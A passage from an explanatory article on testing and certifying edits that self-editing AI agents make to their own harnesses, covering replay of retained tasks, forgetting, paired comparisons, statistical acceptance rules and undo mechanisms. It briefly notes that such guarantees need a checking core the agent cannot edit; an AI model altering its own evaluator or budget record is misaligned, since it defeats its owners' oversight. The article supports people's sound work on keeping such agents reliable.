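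The post leaves out who or what wrote the three changes, so it is not evidence about self-edits in particular. A self-editing agent could plausibly make any of them, since each saves time or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes and providers charge for).

### Testing the harness without the model

The idle-session fault shows up in the model's behaviour, but it doesn't take a model to detect it. If the model's replies are fixed, the rest of the harness is ordinary code, and a test can check what it sends. In an invented harness with one request per message, the test might look like this:

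```python
def test_clears_old_reasoning_once():
    model, clock = FakeModel(), FakeClock()
    session = Session(model, clock)
    session.send("find the bug")
    clock.advance(minutes=61)
    for message in ["fix it", "run the tests", "explain the fix"]:
        session.send(message)
    cleared = [r.clears_old_reasoning for r in model.requests]
    assert cleared == [False, True, False, False]
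```

With the fault, the list ends in `True, True, True` and the test fails in every run. A test that stopped at the first message after the idle hour would pass, because the correct and faulty programs send the same request at that point. As with the Windows file, the coverage gap is an undistinguished input, but here the input is a sequence of messages.

A test of this kind can only confirm that the new line is in the prompt, which is what the edit intended. It can't show whether shorter replies lead to worse code, because that depends on how the model behaves and may differ between models.

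### Thirty-five releases with the same model

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the harness, whereas comparisons of agents usually do the reverse. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, twice each on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All 3,500 runs used one copy of the model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B on the researchers' own server, so no provider could update it unnoticed.

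The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with no significant trend over time (rank correlation 0.208, p = 0.231). The best release, at 39%, was an early one. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The starting prompt had grown by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. Each turn resends the whole conversation, so the two increases multiply.

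Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced two of the jumps to particular code changes. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, released a day apart, token use rose by 52% while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26%. One change rewrote the search tools, and another altered how tool output reaches the model. Between versions 0.2.3 and 0.3.0, token use rose by 131%. Every change in both releases had passed the project's automated checks, none of which measured token use.

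The jump to version 0.3.0 is harder to call a regression, because the share of tasks solved rose from 26% to 33%. That rise may be due to chance, since two runs of the same release disagreed about whether a task was solved in 12.3% of cases. This much disagreement is enough to put two identical releases almost seven percentage points apart about one time in twenty. The full range across releases, from 23% to 39%, is wider than chance would normally produce, so some releases probably differed in quality. The absence of a trend doesn't show that every edit was harmless. The study also left out version 0.0.11, in which a bug had disabled many of the tools, and it used one fairly small model, which may respond to a harness differently from a stronger model.

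The researchers sorted the code changes by the part of the harness they touched. Quality losses most often accompanied changes to the layer that communicates with the model and to the part that manages the conversation. Claude Code's idle-session fault was in the same area.

### Replaying retained tasks

A regression test for quality has to run the whole agent. It replays retained tasks, which are tasks the agent handled successfully before the edit. The edited agent gets the same task from the same starting state, with the same model, time limit and oracle. This corresponds to a pass-to-pass test, except that a pass is evidence about the agent's probability of success.

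*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replayed tasks on an agent that was rewriting its own harness. The agent could edit its prompts, tools and middleware (code that runs between the agent's steps and can add messages to the conversation). It learned from 80 tasks, some of them command-line jobs and the rest expert-level questions in mathematics and physics, and changed its harness 20 times. The researchers saved six versions of the harness and ran each once on all 80 tasks.

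| Harness updates so far | Tasks solved | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 4 |
| 4 | 38 | 7 |
| 8 | 37 | 8 |
| 12 | 42 | 6 |
| 16 | 6 | 66 |
| 20 | 43 | 5 |

The collapse after update 16 came mainly from one fault in how the middleware built its messages. The rest of the harness expected each message to be an object of a certain type, with a list of blocks as its content. Update 19 corrected the type but left the content as a plain string, and update 20 put the string into a block. The tasks had little in common, but they all used this code, so an error of a few characters made most of them fail before the model's ability could affect the result. A unit test that passed one middleware message to the program's token counter would probably have caught the fault in a fraction of a second. Replay also caught it, but took 80 agent runs. Comparing only the original and final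 versions would have missed it.

The final version solved 13 tasks that the original had failed and failed four that the original had solved. Zheng and colleagues define forgetting as

max(0, original score − final score),

which is zero here, because the gains outnumber the losses. An owner who needs those four tasks has to look at them one by one. Two of them had already switched between success and failure in earlier versions, as an unreliable task would even if nobody edited anything. One had failed in every version since the original. The last, which involves reorganising a large dataset, succeeded in four versions in a row and then ended in errors in the last two, so it looks most like a real regression. With one run per version, none of these readings is certain.

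### Forgetting while learning something else

Self-editing agents usually learn from recent failures, so older abilities can decline while nobody tests them. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* for four kinds of update: to an agent's workflow, its skills, its memory and the model itself. In the workflow experiment, they built an agent on simple customer-service tasks and then let a model rewrite its workflow to handle complex ones. The model kept adding validation steps. Each was a reasonable response to some failure, but together they made the workflow reject valid actions that were only slightly unusual.

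A variant of the method reminded the model of the original workflow's goals, output rules and precautions whenever it made a change. When GPT-5.1 did the rewriting, the agent produced with reminders later solved 52.8% of the simple tasks and 33.4% of the complex ones, against 41.8% and 23.9% for the agent produced by the unrestricted method. These figures don't show how much either agent lost in the rewriting, because measuring that would require the original agent's score on the simple tasks.

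Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the losses directly in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* They gave agents several groups of tasks in sequence and kept the model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, fixed. After each group, they tested the agent on held-out tasks from all the groups, running each task eight times. They measured two kinds of loss. Interference is a drop in the agent's score on a group below the original agent's score, before the agent has trained on that group. Forgetting is a drop in its score on a group between the end of training on that group and the end of the whole sequence.

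In the clearest case, two groups of tasks use the same tools. In the first group, the user leaves out information and the agent has to ask for it. In the second, the user supplies everything, and unnecessary questions count against the agent. GEPA, a method that rewrites part of the system prompt, trained on the first group and then the second.

| Tasks | Original agent | After training on missing information | After training on both groups |
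|---|---|---|---|
| Information missing | 53.8% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Information complete | 77.3% | about 78.6% | 83.8% |

The agent gained 15.5 points by learning to ask necessary questions, then lost 13 of them when it learned not to ask needless ones. With eight runs on each of 50 tasks, a drop that large is very unlikely to be luck. The final agent scores better than the original on both groups of tasks, so the loss shows up only when the final agent is compared with the intermediate version. A replay therefore has to use the latest accepted version as its baseline and add newly mastered tasks to the retained set.

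Another method in the experiment, Meta-Harness, accepted an edit only if it raised the score on validation tasks from the current group. Tasks from earlier groups didn't affect the decision, and in one sequence the agent lost about half of the 8.9 points it had gained on its first group. Storing new notes without rewriting old ones didn't prevent forgetting either. An agent that looked up its most similar past experience lost 8 of the 12.5 points it had gained on the tasks with missing information, because requests that looked alike required opposite responses.

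### How often an unchanged agent fails its own retained tasks

In August 2026, a test of a system called Recuris measured how much of this apparent damage comes from chance. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues let an agent revise its stored skills and the rules for using them, and accepted a revision only if it passed a check on a small set of tasks. Each version attempted each task four times. The accepted revisions broke 4 of the 42 tasks (9.5%) that the previous version had solved in all four attempts, whereas a rerun of an unchanged version broke 25.9%.

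"Broke" here seems to mean that the agent no longer succeeded in every attempt, since none of the four tasks dropped to zero successes. On that reading, the 25.9% is not surprising. A task with a true success rate of 93% has a 75% chance of succeeding four times in a row, so about a quarter of such tasks will fail at least once in the next four attempts. The runs varied even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next token.

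If accepted revisions broke tasks as often as plain reruns do, four or fewer breaks in 42 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. This doesn't show that revising an agent makes it steadier than leaving it alone, because the check chose which revisions to accept using the same small set of tasks, and so favoured revisions whose runs happened to go well. The rejected revisions broke tasks about as often as the unchanged version did. The revisions also concerned memory, and a faulty edit to a shared tool could do far more damage.

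The small check also led Yu and colleagues to reject good revisions. One scored 6.2 points above the original on 12 tasks, but they rejected it because the 95% interval, from −8.3 to +22.9, included zero. On 86 other tasks, the same revision later scored 11.9 points above the original, with an interval from 4.7 to 19.2.

### Why one rerun is not enough

Qwen Code shows how unreliable a list of retained tasks can be when it rests on a single success. Its releases solved 30.5% of tasks, and two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3%. Half of the disagreements are a success followed by a failure, so the share of solved tasks that fail on an immediate rerun is about

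(0.123 / 2) / 0.305 ≈ 20%.

One retained task in five fails on a rerun even though nobody has edited anything. This happens because the list favours tasks on which the agent was lucky the first time, and that luck does not carry over to the rerun.

Suppose an owner has 100 retained tasks. An edit completely breaks two of them, and the agent still succeeds on each of the other 98 with 90% probability. One replay produces about 12 failures, of which about ten are false alarms. Rerunning those 12 leaves the two real regressions and about one false alarm, and a third run usually leaves only the two. Repetition therefore finds total losses with few extra runs. As with flaky tests, it matters that the owner counts every result and doesn't just accept the first success.

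Partial losses take many more runs to detect. The next table gives the approximate number of runs each version needs on one task for the comparison to detect the drop four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| True success rate before and after the edit | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 20 |
| 90% to 70% | 62 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85% | 690 |

### What paired runs add, and what they cost

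To find out whether the agent has become worse overall, its owner can run a paired comparison, in which the old and new versions attempt the same many tasks under the same conditions, and average the differences. The owner needs to run the old version again because luck in its earlier results helped determine which tasks are on the list, and because a hosted model or an outside service may have changed since the last test.

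With n tasks and k runs of each version per task, the standard error of the average difference (the typical size of its random error) is about

√(2v / nk),

where v is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. Two runs of one task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so Qwen Code's 12.3% gives v ≈ 0.06. Fifty tasks with two runs each then have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If each version attempted a different random set of 50 tasks, the error would be about 8.5 points, because one set might simply be harder. Pairing removes that part of the noise at no extra cost.

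Halving the remaining noise takes four times as many runs. For an agent as variable as Qwen Code, an 80% chance of detecting a drop of three percentage points would require about 1,070 runs of each version, or about 21 on each of the 50 tasks. At 668,000 tokens per run, judging one edit would take about 1.4 billion tokens across both versions.

Most edits don't justify the expense of a long paired comparison. Tests with a fake model cost almost nothing and catch faults in the messages the harness sends. A single replay can reveal a collapse from 42 tasks to 6. Long paired comparisons make most sense for edits to text that the model reads, such as prompts, tool descriptions and error messages, because no cheaper test can measure their effect. Comparing the old version with itself, using the same tasks and number of runs, shows how large a difference the owner should ignore. Yu and colleagues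 did this on 86 tasks with four attempts each and found an average difference of zero, with an interval of about seven points on either side.

Even a precise average can hide the loss of one required behaviour. Suppose one of the 50 tasks involves a Windows file, and the text-based `replace_text` makes the agent fail it every time. The average falls by at most two points, which is well within the noise of two runs per task. Running that one task repeatedly would reveal the loss quickly.

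## What can be certified about one edit, and about many

A paired comparison estimates how much an edit has changed an agent, and an acceptance rule turns that estimate into a decision to accept or reject the edit. A certificate supports that decision by stating a guarantee about the edit and the assumptions the guarantee depends on.

| Basis of the certificate | What it promises | What it depends on |
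|---|---|---|
| Proof | The edit is useful, or preserves the stated requirements, on every input | A correct formal description of the tool and its surroundings |
| Check of every input up to a certain size | No input of that size exposes a difference | Larger inputs causing no new faults |
| Clean runs drawn from real use | The failure rate is below a stated limit, at a stated confidence | Future use resembling the sample, and an oracle that notices failures |
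| Error budget over many edits | It is unlikely that any adopted edit was a bad one | A valid test of each edit |
| Gains on failed tasks weighed against changes on retained tasks | Average performance very probably rises | The average being what the owner cares about |

### Proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires the strongest certificate, a proof that making the change is more useful than carrying on unchanged and searching for other proofs. A proof can be about probabilities, so randomness alone doesn't rule one out. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the practical difficulty is formally modeling a complex learning system and then proving something about it. If an agent edits its own prompt, the formal model would have to describe how a language model responds to the new wording, and nobody has a usable description of that.

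Proofs are more practical for small functions. Although no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, a checker can compare two versions on every input up to a fixed size. For `replace_text`, it could have both versions replace `a` with `b` in each of the 65,793 possible files of at most two bytes. The one-byte file `\x80` would expose the text-based version's problem with other encodings. The file `a\r` would expose that version's problem with line endings, because Python also turns a lone carriage return into a line feed.

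Trying every possible file becomes impossible as files get longer. A solver can check longer files by treating the bytes as unknowns and searching for values that make the two versions disagree. In *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024), Taneja, Laird and colleagues had a language model rewrite loops to process several numbers at once. They compared the rewrites with the originals using Alive2, a checker for compiler code that follows loops only up to a set number of rounds, and verified 38.2% of the rewrites in a benchmark. A rewrite without a proof isn't necessarily wrong, since the solver may have run out of time.

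The certificate covers only files within the size bound. A version of `replace_text` that cuts off files after 10,000 bytes would pass the check on two-byte files. A solver also needs a description of everything `replace_text` calls, including the library function that causes the fault in the text-based version.

### Clean runs from real use

Sampling gives a weaker certificate that needs no formal model. Suppose a checker draws n calls at random from the tool's real use, runs the new version on each, and finds no failure. If the new version fails on a share p of all uses, the chance of this happening is

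(1 − p)^n.

With a failure rate of p = 1%, the chance of n clean runs first drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 clean runs exclude a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. For small p, the number of runs needed is about 3/p.

The 95% describes how the check performs on bad tools. It isn't the probability that this particular tool is good, which also depends on how often the agent proposes bad edits.

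If 0.5% of uses involve Windows files, the text-based `replace_text` fails on 0.5% of uses. The chance that 300 runs include no Windows files is 0.995^300, or about 22%. The certificate would still be correct in that case, because a 0.5% failure rate is below the 1% limit. It takes 598 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one Windows file.

Hand-written tests can't replace the random sample. Their author chooses the inputs, so the share that pass doesn't estimate the share of real uses that would succeed. If 296 more Unix files were added to the three tests for `replace_text`, all 299 tests would pass, but they would be no more likely to reveal the lost carriage returns. Hand-written tests can, however, cover rare cases that a random sample might miss, since an author who thinks of Windows files can include one.

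A log of past calls is closer to a random sample, but it has weaknesses. Hundreds of calls from one session on one project are weaker evidence than the same number from different projects. A checker that looks only at the tool's reply will miss carriage returns lost from a file and count the run as clean. If the agent repairs a fault that the sample exposed, the repaired version needs a new sample. An edit can also change how the agent uses the tool, and the old log doesn't include the new uses.

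In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates required of systems on which lives depend. A test that excluded a rate of one failure per billion hours at 95% confidence would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Combining several separately written versions of the software doesn't avoid the problem, because the calculation then assumes that the versions fail independently, and experiments can't establish independence at such low rates.

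Calls to a file editor take milliseconds, so computing time is less of an obstacle. But ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million independent examples of real use, and few harnesses will have that many on record.

### From one edit to fifty

Small risks add up when an agent keeps editing. If each of fifty edits independently has a 1% chance of removing a required behaviour, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

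The errors of the check add up too. If each edit has to pass 299 clean runs, a tool with a failure rate of at least 1% has almost a 5% chance of getting through each time. An owner who wants to keep the total chance of such a mistake below 5% can divide this error budget equally, which leaves 0.1% for each of the fifty edits. Each edit then needs 688 clean runs:

ln(0.001) / ln(0.99) ≈ 687.3.

A guarantee that covers all fifty edits takes a little over twice as many runs per edit. The edits don't have to be independent, because the chance of at least one mistake is never more than the sum of the chances for each edit.

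If the checker judges each version against the three rules of `replace_text`, it counts faults left by earlier edits as failures again, so the last certificate covers the whole tool. If it only compares each version with the one before, fifty edits could each break just under 1% of uses and together break almost half. Wu and colleagues mention research on medical prediction models in which this kind of gradual decline is called "bio-creep".

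### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues replace Schmidhuber's proof with statistical evidence that an edit raises the average score on a specified range of tasks. The owner sets an error budget δ for the system's whole life, which limits the chance of ever adopting an edit that brings no improvement. One way to divide it gives attempt number k the amount

α(k) = δ / [k(k + 1)].

These amounts never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are, so nobody has to know the number in advance. With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5% and would need 368 clean runs, while the fiftieth gets about 0.002% and would need 1,079.

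The procedure fixes the new version, the old version and the scoring rule before any evidence is examined. It then reserves that attempt's share of the budget, collects fresh results, and adopts the edit only if they meet the threshold. Rejected and interrupted attempts also use up their share. If the program restarts, it must continue the count, since starting again from attempt 1 would use the same budget twice. The guarantee also requires a protected checking core, because the agent must not be able to edit the evaluator or the record of the budget.

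Ordinary statistical tests require a fixed number of runs. If a checker looks after every run and stops as soon as the result seems good, a useless edit gets many chances to be lucky. An anytime-valid test allows this kind of checking. One version gives both agents the same fresh tasks and records X = 1 if only the new agent succeeds, X = −1 if only the old one does, and X = 0 otherwise. It starts with a score of E = 1 and multiplies it after each task by

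1 + λX,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the checker chose beforehand. If the edit brings no improvement, E doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The checker can therefore stop and accept the edit as soon as E reaches 1/α.

With λ = 0.25 and α = 5%, E has to reach 20, which takes 14 wins in a row. On the tenth attempt, the budget formula gives α = 0.045%, so E has to reach 2,200, which takes 35 wins in a row.

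Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 sequences of 40 changes to a program that calculates integrals. When a quick screening on eight tasks decided which changes to adopt, 76.5% of the sequences included at least one adopted change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, none did, and the program's final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% against 75.8%), but this took about nine times as many evaluations. However, a separate 5% test of each change, without a shared budget, also avoided adopting any such changes and needed fewer evaluations than the error budget.

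In a second set of simulations, the shared budget did reduce the share of sequences with mistakes, from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect on the score, which are harmless to an owner who mainly wants to preserve behaviour. The final results were worse because the stricter tests also rejected useful changes. The certificate also covers only the average score, which can rise while one required behaviour disappears.

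### Test sets that wear out

The guarantee needs fresh evidence for each attempt, but an agent's owner may have only a few hundred tasks. Held-out tests also become less independent with each edit they are used to judge.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several rules for accepting edits, using 200 reusable validation tasks. They tested each combination of three benchmarks and two language models in five runs of 30 rounds. Under the rule that accepted any edit with a higher validation score, an average of 45.6% of the accepted edits did not improve performance on separate test tasks. Of two rules based on the Statistical Gödel Machine, one never accepted an edit and the other accepted only three across all its runs.

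The TRUST rule limits the expected share of accepted edits that do unacceptable damage, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of even one mistake. TRUST also requires stronger evidence when a task has been used to judge earlier edits. In the main experiment, it allowed a loss of up to ten percentage points. The correction for reuse lowered this limit to eight points if every task in the sample had been used before.

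With TRUST, an average of 2.8% of accepted edits brought no improvement. The agents ended 24.8 points better than they started, compared with about 23.6 for the simple rule, so the simple rule's many mistakes made little difference to the final result. They had a larger effect during the runs, since the largest drop in a run averaged 5.0 points with the simple rule and 0.05 with TRUST.

The formal guarantee is much looser than these results. It allows up to 30% of accepted edits, on average, to lose ten points or more, and losing all Windows files would lower the score by only half a point. The size of the correction for reused tasks is also an assumption, and Gao and colleagues don't offer a way to determine it from data.

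### The Two-Gate rule

An average can rise because an edit repairs failed tasks, even if it damages retained ones. The Two-Gate rule, which Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, published in September 2026, measures the two groups separately. Let Z be the share of uses on which the current agent fails. The change in the average score is then

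L + (1 − Z) × (average change on retained tasks),

where L is Z times the average improvement on failed tasks. A task on which the agent succeeds nine times in ten counts mostly as retained and partly as failed.

Suppose the edit changes the success rate on retained tasks by at most δ on average, counting rises and falls alike. In the worst case, all of that change is loss. If L is at least λ, the average score still rises as long as

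λ > (1 − Z)δ.

If an agent fails 20% of its tasks and its owner allows δ = 0.05, the gain λ must exceed 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Failed tasks are a fifth of all tasks, so the success rate on them must rise by more than 20 percentage points.

The checker has only estimates of these quantities, which the rule marks with a hat. The first gate requires the estimated gain to reach a threshold τ, and the second requires the estimated change on retained tasks to be at most δ. The threshold must also leave room for the errors, ε:

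τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0.

Suppose the checker has a random sample of about 6,600 tasks and another 1,060 failed ones, and a task always has the same outcome when repeated. Allowing each estimate a 1% chance of exceeding its error bound, the paper's formulas give ε_Z = 0.02, ε_L = 0.042 and ε_D = 0.05. The threshold then has to exceed

0.042 + 0.82 × 0.10 = 0.124.

The edit now has to raise the success rate on failed tasks by more than 62 points, instead of 20.

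An agent based on a language model makes this much harder, because its results vary between runs. To estimate the success rate on every task to within two points, the same formulas require about 19,000 runs of each version per task, or roughly 240 million runs in total. The required improvement on failed tasks rises to 87 points. These are worst-case formulas, and sharper ones could reduce the number of runs, but few owners could carry out anything close to that many. Very few runs won't work either. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each retained task, running the same version twice gives different results on 18% of the tasks on average, so even an unchanged agent would seem to exceed the limit of 5%.

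The rule also has a performance ceiling. The gain from failed tasks can't be larger than Z, so as failures become rare, there is less left to gain than the rule sets aside for possible losses. In terms of the agent's average score J, the rule can approve an edit only if

J < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε,

where ε combines the errors of measurement. If the score is simply the success rate and δ = 0.05, the ceiling is about 95% with perfect measurement and about 91% with the sample above. An agent that already does better may still improve, but this rule can't certify the improvement.

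Cai and colleagues also propose a rule that subtracts measured losses, whereas the Two-Gate rule assumes the largest loss that δ allows. The proposed rule can approve edits above the ceiling, but as the agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining gains shrink and the number of runs needed to confirm them grows without limit.

In an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, agents produced 288 edits to a problem-solving harness. On separate audit tasks, 95 of them appeared to meet the chosen target, but only two passed validation on 48 tasks. Further runs confirmed that at least one of the rejected edits was an improvement. The target allowed an average change of 50 points on retained tasks, so meeting it would guarantee an overall improvement only for an agent that fails more than 90% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how often a small validation set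 rejects promising edits, but it provides little evidence about whether edits preserve old behaviour.

### Simpler rules in current systems

Systems that edit their own harnesses mostly use simpler rules. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent learn from one set of tasks and keeps a second set hidden from it. *HarnessX* (2026) protects individual tasks, while *MOSS* (2026) focuses on repairing failures and leaves the final decision to the user.

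| System | When it adopts an edit | A loss it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | Neither set has fewer passes than before, and at least one has more | One task lost and two gained in the same set |
| HarnessX | No recorded task that the agent had solved now fails | A behaviour that no recorded task uses |
| MOSS | The edit does well on a batch of past failures, and the user approves it | A behaviour used only in tasks that already worked |

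Self-Harness improved the results on both sets for all three models on all three benchmarks. This is partly to be expected, because the rule rejects any edit that lowers either result, and the hidden set was used both to select the edits and to calculate the final scores. Some gains are too large for this to explain, such as GLM-5's rise from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that involve several applications. Others are small. On the 33 hidden tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5 rose from 48.5% to 50.0%.

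If results vary randomly between runs, an edit with no effect passes this rule at least a quarter of the time, unless exact ties are very common. If several edits pass in the same round, Self-Harness merges them, and the published procedure doesn't test the combination before making it the new baseline. Two edits that work separately could therefore break something together and lower the standard for the next round. Zhang and colleagues say that riskier changes need stricter rules than requiring that the pass rate not fall.

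Self-Harness allows a gain to offset a lost task. The HarnessX rule would reject an edit that loses a task, but random failures can make it reject good edits too. If an agent has solved 50 tasks and succeeds on each 95% of the time, it has only an 8% chance of passing all 50 again. One HarnessX experiment gave each task two attempts. If one success is enough, the chance of passing all 50 rises to 88%, but a task whose success rate falls to 50% still passes 75% of the time.

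When an edit helps some tasks and harms others, HarnessX can keep both versions of the harness and send each task to the version that has done better on similar ones. The edit then has to preserve performance only on the tasks sent to its version. This keeps the useful change, but a new kind of task may go to a version that nobody has tested on it.

MOSS tests the edit on temporary copies of the agent, and the user can read the plans and code changes before approving it. If a health check fails after the agent switches to the new version, MOSS automatically restores the old one. In its published example, the average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61. A careful user might notice that `read_bytes` has become `read_text`, but the health check would probably still pass, because the tool still starts and returns "ok".

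### When a rare behaviour disappears

The Two-Gate rule can accept an edit that removes a required behaviour completely. Suppose 0.5% of an agent's retained tasks involve Windows files, and the text-based `replace_text` makes the agent fail all of them. The average change on retained tasks is then at most 0.005, a tenth of the allowed 0.05. More runs wouldn't help, because the rule permits this loss even if the checker measures it perfectly.

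Cai and colleagues acknowledge this problem. For a group that makes up a share w of retained tasks, the rule limits the average change only to δ/w. With δ = 0.05 and w = 0.005, the limit is 10, which has no effect because a success rate can't change by more than 1. They also describe a stricter version that limits the average change among the worst-affected tasks, but it could need around 200 times as many tasks to protect a group as small as 0.5%.

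One reply is that critical behaviours need their own tests, with no allowance for failure. This is convincing for `replace_text`, because a test with one Windows file takes a fraction of a second and no gain elsewhere can make up for failing it. If one file seems too few, the checker can collect 299 uses that involve Windows files and require all of them to succeed. This would bound the failure rate for such uses below 1%, however rare they are in everyday use.

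The reply depends on somebody having named the behaviour beforehand. The random sample can still reveal a problem that nobody thought of, as long as the problem isn't too rare. An acceptance rule can require an edit to pass every critical test and also do well on average across the random sample.

Requiring zero failures also doesn't work for behaviour that depends on a language model, since even the unedited agent sometimes fails. The owner has to set a minimum success rate instead. It's better to block some actions, such as deleting files without permission, with ordinary code, because a test can check that code without allowing for chance.

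### Undoing an edit

No certificate removes all the risk, so an owner also needs a way to reverse an edit that turns out badly. Restoring an old copy of the tool's code is easy, but it doesn't undo any settings the edit may have changed, files it may have created or background processes it may have started.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. An undo step that sets the limit to 30 works on that machine, but not on one where the limit was 45. If the setting didn't exist before, the undo step should delete it. EvoUndo therefore records the old value, or the fact that there was none, before it makes the edit. It then applies and reverses the edit in many starting states, checking each time that the original state has returned. The final check uses two groups of 20 states that the agent hasn't seen, and the undo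 step must work in at least 19 of each.

An open model, gpt-oss-120b, was asked to make one edit for each of 600 tasks. Of the 478 edits that did what the task required, 197 (41%) failed the check. Asking the model to correct its undo steps, using the usual methods, repaired none of these 197 edits.

Most of these failures occurred because the available commands could not undo the edit. The original commands covered settings, prompts, the list of tools and the routing of requests. Using only these, a search program with full information could reverse just 48 of the 197 edits. With added commands for files, network connections and the order of middleware, it could reverse 191. The model then repaired 142 of the 143 newly reversible edits. Its failures on the 48 that were already reversible came mainly from inadequate feedback. It repaired 38 of them once it was shown exactly which parts of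 the state were still wrong.

The researchers generated the test states themselves, so success in 19 out of 20 isn't an estimate of how often an undo step would work in real use. EvoUndo checks only the parts of the harness it tracks, and it can't take back a message the agent has sent.

Keeping a full copy of the harness is often simpler than writing a separate undo step for each edit, although restoring the copy also removes every later edit. Neither method repairs project files that a faulty tool has already changed. The harness can make those files recoverable by keeping the original of every file that a new tool modifies during a trial period. If 0.5% of uses involve Windows files, a trial of 598 uses has a 95% chance of including at least one such use. Somebody still has to compare the files to notice that the carriage returns are gone.
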